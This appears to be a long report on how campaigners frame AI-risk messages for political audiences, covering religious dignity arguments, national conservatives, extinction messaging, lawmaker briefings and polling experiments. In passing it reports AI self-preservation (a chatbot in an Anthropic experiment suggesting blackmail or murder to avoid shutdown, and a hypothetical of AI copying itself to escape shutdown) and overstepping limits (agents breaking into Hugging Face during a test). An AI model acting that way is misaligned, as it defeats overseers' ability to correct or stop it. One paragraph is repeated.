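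On this view, people have a worth that doesn't depend on how useful or clever they are, so nobody should treat them as data or as a cost to cut. They also have responsibilities, such as raising children and judging right from wrong, that they shouldn't hand over to machines. These responsibilities are the part of the argument most relevant to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work. People ruled by a kind and competent machine would keep their worth but lose their say in how to live. The dignity argument therefore applies even if advanced AI does everything its makers promise, a case that warnings about extinction don't cover.

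### What religious leaders have said

The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* contains the plainest statement about human worth. Delegates of the convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted the resolution in June 2023. They declared that people have value because they bear God's image, and that this value is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". They also called on government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care". According to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*, no other national denomination had yet passed a definitive statement on the subject.

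Some Baptist leaders had worried about AI for years before the resolution. The denomination's ethics commission traces the resolution to a 2019 evangelical statement with more than 70 signatories (ERLC, 2025). When that statement came out, Russell Moore, then the commission's president, said no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI (Christianity Today, 2019).

The 2023 resolution doesn't mention superintelligence, and comes closest when it predicts that new technologies will "even surpass human ability in particular ways". But its account of human worth would still hold up well if superintelligence arrived, because it says people matter because God made them in his image. A cleverer machine would threaten an account that based their worth on being the cleverest beings on Earth.

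The same theology gives believers a reason not to fear extinction from AI. The delegates confessed that God will end the world "in His own time" and that no technology can usurp his power. A Baptist could conclude that AI will never wipe out humanity, whatever its makers do. The delegates did not conclude this, since they asked for regulation. But a speaker who opens with extinction in a Baptist church is likely to hear the argument.

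In May 2025, evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about superintelligence. In their letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), hosted online by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, they supported AI tools that cure diseases "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez organized the letter. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

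The leaders insisted that America win the AI race, though they never mentioned China. "There is no alternative. We must win," they wrote. They wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, but they didn't explain what America should do if winning required a machine that nobody could control. Trump could have quoted the letter to support a ban on such machines or almost any acceleration that stopped short of building one. The leaders' only specific request was for an advisory council, or an existing body with the same job, that would include people of faith and ethicists.

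Fox News counted 18 signatories when the letter came out. The list has stayed open and now includes a retired Church of England vicar and a French writer on digital ethics, so its length doesn't show what American evangelicals think.

The Catholic Church has written more about AI than either group. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. In a passage on autonomous weapons, the note acknowledges researchers' fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival and says this danger deserves serious attention. Most of the note is about more immediate matters such as work, relationships, education and truth.

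Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, has made AI a central concern of his papacy. He chose his name partly because Leo XIII led the Church during the Industrial Revolution and, in *Rerum Novarum*, defended workers' right to organize and earn a living wage. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) notes that Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. He compared the AI race to the Tower of Babel and warned that it could concentrate power, weaken truth and turn people into data points.

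*In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, describes the most original Christian contribution to the debate as the conviction that people "always transcend the sum of their achievements". The Southern Baptists had said almost the same thing three years earlier. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the encyclical's presentation at the Vatican, so the Church is still talking to the industry despite Leo's criticism of it.

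Statements by religious leaders don't show how much AI matters to ordinary churchgoers. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists 11 resolutions that Southern Baptists adopted in June 2026, and none of them is about AI itself. The closest, on online worship, says that digital tools "cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members". The delegates may have felt that they had covered AI in 2023, though much had happened since then.

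### The quotation test

In their survey, Toscano and Stone also asked voters whether they agreed with five real statements about AI, shown in random order without the speakers' names. The speakers included David Sacks, who was then Trump's adviser on AI, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in it.

| Speaker | What the statement claimed | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and their systems should reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life | 60% |
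| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape and help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Almost as many voters disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him. Only 18% disagreed with Altman and 21% with Sacks. Toscano and Stone say that Leo's and Hawley's statements had the highest net agreement. Altman's net agreement was 20 points, and Hawley's was higher, so fewer than 24% can have disagreed with Hawley. The online report does not break down responses to any of the five statements by party, the comparison that would matter most to someone choosing a message for Republicans or Democrats.

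The five statements differ in too many ways for the test to show why one was more popular than another, so the result isn't clear evidence that voters prefer the dignity framing. Leo asks AI developers to have a conscience and doesn't mention any harm that AI has done. Altman could sign his statement without changing anything at OpenAI. Hawley makes several accusations at once, so a voter who agreed about workers but not about "our most cherished ideals" had a reason to withhold support. Andreessen's passage is about twice as long as Leo's and makes a much more extreme claim.

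Hawley's statement also appeals to dignity, since he says that AI works against a man's "worth", but it finished only 6 points ahead of Altman's promise of faster science. If appeals to dignity won voters over, Hawley might have done better. Mild wording could explain Leo's lead just as well.

A fairer experiment would keep the demand the same and vary the reason for it. All participants could read that a human must make the final decision before a court takes a child from its parents. One group would be told the reason is that every person has a sacred worth, another that software makes mistakes, and a third would get no reason. With several versions of each text and enough people in both parties, researchers could test whether appealing to dignity makes the demand more persuasive.

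### Geoffrey Miller and the national conservatives

In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made a much fiercer version of the argument at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) in Washington. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including staff from the Trump administration. Miller is a conservative who has warned about AI for years. He thought that AI safety advocates, most of whom lean left, were ignoring possible allies while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress.

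His talk was called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". He began with extinction but said that many people found it too speculative or too distant to worry about. For the rest of the talk he assumed that humanity would survive, and described what conservatives would lose anyway:

- In education, AI tutors would teach children the values of Bay Area technology companies instead of their parents' values.
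- At work, machines would take every job, and families would depend on government payments forever.
- In marriage, young people who had experienced a perfect artificial partner would find no human good enough.
- In religion, people would worship a false god built by atheists.

He also compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He wanted a worldwide halt to superintelligence development and wanted conservatives to treat its developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

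Miller also answered the objection about China, saying that the United States and China were racing off a cliff and that once both understood this, neither would have a reason to cheat on a ban. This argument works only if both governments believe that nobody can control a superintelligence. A government that thought it could control one would still be tempted to build it in secret.

Miller said the talk went well. He reported good audience questions, many useful conversations and interest from conservative media, including an interview with Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's show *War Room*. There seems to be no independent account of the audience's reaction, and Miller's own account is weak evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

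He was probably speaking to people who already partly agreed with him. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, an online post with long excerpts from The Verge's coverage, reports that nearly all the speakers were deeply suspicious of the technology industry. Michael Toscano told the conference that Americans were being asked to give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren" to beat China, and he proposed working with labor unions. Later Miller took the microphone to berate Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, and called the AI industry "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". The Verge's reporter thought that by the end nobody seemed to agree with Sankar.

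UnHerd described a more divided movement, in which one faction wants to use technology to rebuild American industry and another wants to protect existing ways of life from it. Hawley spoke for the second faction when he attacked the industry's "post-humanist agenda" from the main stage. Either way, people who attend a national conservatism conference in Washington are not typical Republican voters.

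When Miller published his text, Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, objected that it presented AI as something liberals were doing to conservatives. A liberal who heard that AI would spread secular, left-wing values might support it for that reason, and one who had never thought about AI might support it because conservatives hated it.

Miller answered that he too wanted to keep AI safety from becoming a cause of the left or the right. He aimed to find arguments that appealed about equally to people with different values. Conservatives care more about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so he talked to them about those, and he might talk to liberals about inequality.

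Miller answered that he too wanted to keep AI safety from becoming a cause of the left or the right. He aimed to find arguments that appealed about equally to people with different values. Conservatives care more about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so he talked to them about those, while he might talk to liberals about inequality.

Miller's answer is a good defense of moral reframing, but it doesn't explain why the talk also needed insults. Feinberg and Willer's patriotic argument for same-sex marriage worked on conservatives without attacking anyone. The best case for Miller's approach is that sharing an audience's dislikes shows that a speaker belongs, which matters when most people who warn about AI are outsiders to the movement. An experiment could test how Republicans and Democrats respond to his talk with and without the attacks, but nobody appears to have run one.

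Another critic, quoted in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, doubted that the alliance would last. Many of the complaints at the conference seemed to him to be that AI had the wrong politics, which a company could fix by releasing a conservative chatbot that was no safer. He also expected much of the support to vanish if Trump came out in favor of AI. Miller asked in reply how many Trump supporters he had talked to about AI safety, which was a fair question because the critic had based his view on the quotations and the movement's past behavior. Trump has since argued against a slowdown, yet a majority of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey still thought AI was developing too quickly. That is some evidence against a complete collapse, though the survey measured general worry, not support for a ban on superintelligence.

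### Is dignity a conservative theme?

So far there is little evidence that dignity appeals especially to the right, although Miller assumed it would and moral foundations theory suggests the same. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message "AI is dehumanizing" did slightly better with liberals. Engagious published no scores, and the groups were small enough that the difference could easily be chance, but a strong conservative advantage would probably have been visible.

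Leo's encyclical does not fit the assumption either. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) describes it as directly criticizing the power of Big Tech and warning about inequality and weakened democracy. A Democratic senator could make most of the same arguments.

The word "dignity" may appeal widely partly because people fill in its meaning themselves. In June 2026 the Southern Baptists used "human dignity" in the title of a resolution on immigration, and in another resolution they opposed assisted suicide, citing the sanctity of life. Supporters of assisted suicide call it "death with dignity." On AI, a conservative who hears "dehumanizing" may think of a chatbot that replaces a pastor, while a liberal may think of a warehouse where software times every movement. Both will respond favorably to the message, but they may want different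 laws.

### Secular versions and mixed audiences

The argument from human dignity does not depend on belief in God. Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as a means, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights begins from the "inherent dignity" of every person. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued on similar grounds that computers should not do certain jobs, such as a therapist's or a judge's, even if they became able to, because those jobs require respect and understanding from another person. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy.

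European law already contains a modest version of this. The European Union's privacy regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. A bank that lets a program refuse loans may have to let the applicant put her case to a human being. The rule protects her even if the program is more accurate than the loan officer, so its purpose is not only to prevent errors.

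Secular arguments for human dignity have a weakness that the Baptists' religious argument avoids, though only for people who accept it. Kant based human dignity on the capacity to reason. If reason is what counts, a superintelligence might deserve more respect than its makers, and a person with severe dementia might deserve less than other people. Secular speakers can say instead that people matter because they can suffer and love, but an opponent may ask whether a future machine could also do both.

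About three in ten American adults have no religious affiliation, and they lean heavily Democratic. Even among voters with children at home, Toscano and Stone's survey found that more worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects (38%) than about society's morals (33%) or passing on religious practice (26%). A speaker who uses scripture in front of a mixed audience risks suggesting that the rest of the argument is for believers only.

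The evangelical leaders ran a greater risk of alienating readers who aren't Republicans. Their letter told Trump that he led the world "by Divine Providence", echoed his slogan about making America great and called him "the AI President". That may have been a good way to get his attention, but a Democratic senator would find it hard to share the letter with a colleague.

Religious groups have used plainer language when lobbying Congress about state AI laws. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI can have unintended consequences even when used for good purposes, and that federal and state governments both have to protect citizens from harm. In November 2025, faith leaders wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers to oppose another attempt at preemption, in a letter available from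 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that lobbies on AI policy. They called themselves "faith leaders committed to ethical technology policy", a description that readers can accept without sharing their faith.

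## Stating loss of control and extinction directly

The framings discussed so far all begin with something the audience already cares about, such as China, wages, children or faith. Some campaigners instead believe AI could kill everyone and deliberately say so in the same words to politicians of every party.

### The case for saying it outright

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about advanced AI for longer than almost any other organization. In its 2024 communications strategy, it set out to convince major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It still wants humanity to build smarter-than-human machines someday, but only after learning how to do so safely.

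Well-meaning people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and avoid seeming weird, but MIRI declined for three reasons. Many other groups were already being diplomatic, often while agreeing with MIRI in private. Audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Finally, MIRI was asking for so much that, in its view, "nothing but the full unvarnished message will motivate the action that is required".

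The last reason is the most important. A senator worried about layoffs can vote for retraining and feel that she has dealt with AI, and one worried about chatbots' effects on children can vote for liability laws. A worldwide halt would mean giving up a very profitable technology and persuading rival countries to do the same. MIRI thinks lawmakers will accept this only if they believe the alternative is death, and that otherwise they will weaken any bill in negotiations until it is useless.

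How convincing this is depends on what a campaigner wants. If she wants companies to test models or report incidents, the risks lawmakers already worry about can be reason enough. MIRI also has a smaller request, an "off-switch", which would have governments and companies prepare now so that they could halt dangerous AI development later. A defense official might want that without expecting AI to kill anyone.

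### What lawmakers have signed

The best evidence that politicians will listen to the direct message comes from the United Kingdom. ControlAI, a nonprofit based there, meets lawmakers to tell them about extinction risk "without mincing words", according to its *2025 Impact report*. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the introductory briefings she gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. She asked politicians to support a short statement, which opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

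When ControlAI first showed them the statement, parliamentary staff and members of Parliament said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, 125 politicians from across the parties had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three full-time staff did the work, and roughly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI gained about 94 signatures a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a British climate campaign that relies on pressure from constituents instead of briefings. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and they acknowledge this connection. Politicians who agree to a meeting are also probably more open to the subject than those who don't.

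The staffers were wrong about the word, but the signatures are weaker evidence for the direct approach than they seem. The statement attributes the warning of extinction to other people, while claiming itself that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It asks for binding regulation, which it says the British government had already promised. A cautious MP could sign it while doubting that AI will ever kill anyone. García Martínez says that a growing number of politicians have since called for a ban on superintelligence, which is better evidence.

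In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. It defines an emergency by the likelihood of severe damage to infrastructure, national security or human life, so supporting it also doesn't require believing that AI could cause human extinction. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. Most of the politicians ControlAI meets are also outside the government. lgonza counted nearly nine industry representatives for every one from outside the industry in ministers' meetings about AI at the British department responsible for technology.

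The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Signatories included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Cheat sheet*, a guide for volunteers who lobby legislators, reports more than 136,000 signatories in total. But the statement's introduction mentions extinction last, after economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, and national security, so Bannon and Rice may have signed for different reasons.

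ControlAI's British statement puts extinction first and asks only for regulation, while its American statement puts extinction last and asks for a ban. Signatures on either statement therefore don't show whether politicians would sign a demand for a ban based on extinction alone, and MIRI's argument depends most on their willingness to do so.

ControlAI's American campaign is newer. With little more than one full-time person, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, but lgonza doesn't say how many of them took a public position. In Britain, García Martínez found that a politician's party mattered less than personal factors such as a background in computer science or a child working in technology. American lawmakers may differ more by party, because Republicans who call for a halt have to contradict their president.

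Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest in seeking a halt. In September 2026 he was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. He also arranged a closed briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for colleagues of both parties, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. But he used more familiar arguments in public at the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum where he and Bannon were the main speakers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes him complaining there that a handful of the world's richest people make nearly all the decisions about AI.

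### How the two messages poll

Warnings about loss of control describe a mechanism that listeners can examine, while a warning of extinction such as "everyone will die" gives only an outcome. Someone who hears that an AI system might copy itself to other computers to avoid a shutdown, for example, can ask how that would happen and who could prevent it.

The loss-of-control framing polls very well, and equally well in both parties. In the clearest example, 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey wanted the government to keep AI under human control. However, hardly anyone opposes that goal, and "human control" can mean several things. Someone who thinks a few companies have too much power over AI might say yes without imagining a machine that resists shutdown.

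Questions about extinction are harder to misunderstand. For a Politico poll of September 13–15, 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results by how people voted in 2024:

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 26% | 17% |
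| Moderate risk | 26% | 29% | 27% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know whether to pause | 22% | 13% | 16% |

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) is only partly right to conclude that Americans largely agree on the threat but are split on what to do about it. The first three rows add up to 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters, a gap of 11 points on the threat itself. Support for a pause is 58% among Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters, a gap of 14 points, so most of the disagreement about a pause may come from disagreement about the risk. A message that convinced more Trump voters of the danger might narrow both gaps, unless those voters have already decided to follow Trump on what to do about it.

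The timing probably raised the numbers. The poll began the day after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and soon after an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that AI could kill everyone.

Earlier polls used different words and divided people in different ways, so the table below shows only a rough trend.

| Poll | What respondents said | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) | AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence | about 75% of Democrats | about 75% of Republicans |
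| YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 2023 figures | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% of Democrats | 53% of Republicans |
| Blaze Media, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% of Harris voters | 61% of Trump voters |
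| YouGov, latest figures | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |

Well before the warnings of September 2026, the University of Massachusetts poll by Eichen and colleagues found that majorities in both parties saw AI as a threat to "the future of humanity." That phrase could include mass unemployment or a loss of freedom, so the question measures something broader than fear of extinction.

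The YouGov figures are the best evidence of a trend because they compare the same two groups over time. Concern among conservatives has hardly changed since 2023, while concern among liberals has risen by 19 points. American opinion on climate change began to divide in a similar way. Part of the gap may have little to do with AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that technology of any kind might end the human race.

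Few voters who expect AI to cause human extinction treat AI as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all respondents, did not list AI.

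These voters may not quite believe their own answer, or they may think the danger is far away or see nothing they can do about it. MIRI could say that they have heard the claim without really understanding it. Either way, a campaigner who repeats the warning is telling them something they already say they believe.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an early survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

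The researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of those who disagreed. One answer could contain several reasons:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
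| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of the people in the first row objected to ranking AI with nuclear war or pandemics, or named climate change as more urgent, but they might still have supported action on AI. The largest difference the researchers found between groups was by age. Among people who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older people.

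These answers are now dated, especially "not yet", because AI can do far more than it could in 2023. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion. But the results suggest that speakers lose some support when they compare AI with other disasters, because the comparison leads the audience to argue about the ranking. ControlAI's statement doesn't mention pandemics or nuclear war.

### Experiments on fear, hope and distraction

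An experiment on 1,200 Americans tested the tone of warnings about extinction and other catastrophes from AI. Participants read a frightening message, a hopeful one, a mixture of both, or, in the control group, none of these. The frightening message raised people's sense of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful message raised support for regulation the most, because it also made people more confident that regulation would work.

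If the groups were equal, each had about 300 people, and the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question had a margin of error of about 8 points. The ranking of fear and hope could therefore easily change in a second experiment. The results still make sense, because people who are frightened and see no remedy may well want everything to stop, and those who think a law could work have a reason to support one.

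*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much longer and blunter message. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

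People estimated twice the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or leave people permanently powerless, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from wide ranges. The average rose by only 6 percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it.

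The study had no control group, its speaker helped write the paper, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Still, the study shows that an hour of hearing the direct message, along with objections to it, didn't make newcomers dismiss the idea. That is encouraging for people who brief lawmakers, since many lawmakers are also new to the argument.

Critics on the left often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe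 but no less concerned about present harms, and present harms still worried them more.

This is good evidence that the public can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where a hearing on extinction takes time that could have gone to discrimination. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, says that funding for opposing camps has polarized the AI debate at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

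These studies don't show whether campaigners should speak differently to Republicans. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about party, and the main findings of the other experiments combine all participants. The comparisons between left and right come from polls, which measure who already believes the warning but not whether hearing it changes anyone's mind.

### Talking to voters and training online creators

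People who talk to voters disagree about how direct to be. In an online discussion in 2026, a campaigner for a candidate with an AI safety agenda wrote that voters were surprisingly open to hearing that companies could lose control of AI or didn't understand how it worked. The campaigner avoided saying that everyone might die because they expected it to discourage people from acting. Another participant replied that most voters hear "loss of control" as a complaint about companies and governments, and would think of an AI takeover only as the plot of a movie. A third said that ordinary people ask him whether AI will take over the world, but take the threat to their jobs more seriously.

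If the second participant is right, campaigners and voters could agree with the same sentence but mean different things by it. That may not matter for winning a vote for a candidate, but it would matter if those voters later had to choose between breaking up an AI company and stopping it from building a certain kind of system. A campaigner could find out what a voter means by asking what they think would happen if companies lost control.

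Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, prefers to mention death right away. He told an audience of online creators that he practices on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers by saying, "I think we might all die." He says they usually want to hear more, but they can be curious about his opinion without having to do anything about it.

His audience in Berkeley had reached the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for people who already make popular videos. At least 60% of what the fellows made during the program had to be about AI's effects on society, such as job losses or catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly talks about AI and work to an audience that is about 70% women.

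Paying creators gets the message to far more people. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The group also sponsored an episode of the science program *SciShow* that got 1.8 million views. Its star, Hank Green, says he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other view seriously.

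The most extreme version of a story tends to get the most attention. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research. It then reached 10 million views. The view count doesn't show that viewers changed their minds or learned what they could do. The Seismic Foundation found that people rank extinction last among their concerns about AI.

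### Science fiction, resignation and free advertising

In the Rethink Priorities survey, few people who disagreed with the extinction statement called it science fiction, although some who simply denied the risk may have had the same thought. Many people first met the idea of killer machines in a movie, and a warning that sounds like one is easy to laugh at, but Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, said that "people relate to that", according to the Los Angeles Times.

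A speaker can also answer with real events, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. This reply works better for loss of control, which a system shows on a small scale when it breaks its limits, than for extinction, which can't happen on a small scale. MIRI accepts this, and says it will be too late by the time anyone can demonstrate the abilities it fears most.

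Many experts also disagree with speakers who present extinction as nearly certain. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless, according to Kestin and Soares. Those estimates are high enough to justify a warning, but if a speaker says that everyone will die, an opponent can easily find a professor who disagrees.

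Another objection is that people who think everyone may die will give up. This could explain why some voters in Jain's survey expect extinction but rank other issues higher, though other explanations fit equally well. In the experiment on fear and hope, however, both messages made people more likely to look for information about AI risks and to discuss them. García Martínez ran into the problem when a politician interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now explains earlier in the conversation what a listener can do. That is easier with a member of Parliament, who can ask a minister a question or sign an amendment, than with someone watching a video.

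Fear can also lead to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, an OpenAI executive blamed "doomers", a hostile name for people who warn of extinction. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Soares's book. One attack isn't enough evidence that the warnings cause violence, but campaigners who say companies may kill everyone have good reason to add that violence is wrong and won't help.

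The last objection is that warnings of extinction advertise AI by implying that it is extremely powerful. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a conservative version of this objection, accuses AI executives of feeding a "moral panic" about their own product. It suggests that Elon Musk called for a slowdown to get rules that hurt his competitors, and it praises Trump for calling the panic a "hoax".

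Landymore reports that only 26% of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. But even a sincere warning can impress investors, so the poll doesn't rule out that companies benefit from these warnings.

The suspicion is more reasonable when companies give the warning than when their critics do. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, whose early investors included major donors to AI safety groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticized its safety practices, denies that advocates are trying to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many of them are too friendly with the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt the companies too much. MIRI can answer the accusation more easily than most because the worldwide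 shutdown it wants would also stop Anthropic's work.

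## Starting with present harms and moving on to catastrophic risk

A speaker with ten minutes can cover both layoffs and extinction. She can start with harms the audience already worries about, then explain why the same companies might build something much more dangerous. People listen more readily to someone talking about a problem they have. A present harm can also be evidence for a future one. If a company couldn't stop its chatbots from starting sexual conversations with a 13-year-old, a listener has some reason to doubt that it could control a far more capable system.

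Adding catastrophic risk seems to take little away from the first topic, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce people's worries about present harms. The drawback of this order is that the audience may never get to the second topic. A 30-second ad is too short for both, and a senator who has just heard about layoffs may be planning a bill on layoffs before the speaker gets to superintelligence.

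### What ranked first and last in October 2025

The main American evidence for starting with present harms comes from a test described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The Seismic Foundation and its partners surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They had written 18 short messages, three each on children, extinction (which they call existential risk), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

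In this MaxDiff test, each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from a set of 18. Each person therefore saw a given message about three times. The test was meant to identify the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did very well, and the three messages on that theme scored closer to one another than those on any other. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction came last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that this was true "across all demographics", but in their detailed results extinction came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth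 out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Weapons messages did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, though either group may have preferred messages about jobs. Because older voters lean Republican, the result may reflect age as much as party. It is still useful to someone addressing conservatives. Listeners can take seriously the catastrophic risk of a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon without believing that a machine could turn against its makers.

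Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can change a theme's rank. One line greatly lowered the mental health average: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. One of the extinction messages may have lowered that theme's average in the same way, or all three may have been weak.

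Jobs came first even though people in Seismic's focus groups rarely connected threats to their own jobs with politics. When people pick the message most likely to make them act, they may be picking the problem they care about most.

Extinction also came last in a British trial, though the order of the other topics differed. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, according to the online essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the highest-scoring topic, not percentages of people willing to act. Jobs might not have come first in the United States if Seismic had tested an environmental theme.

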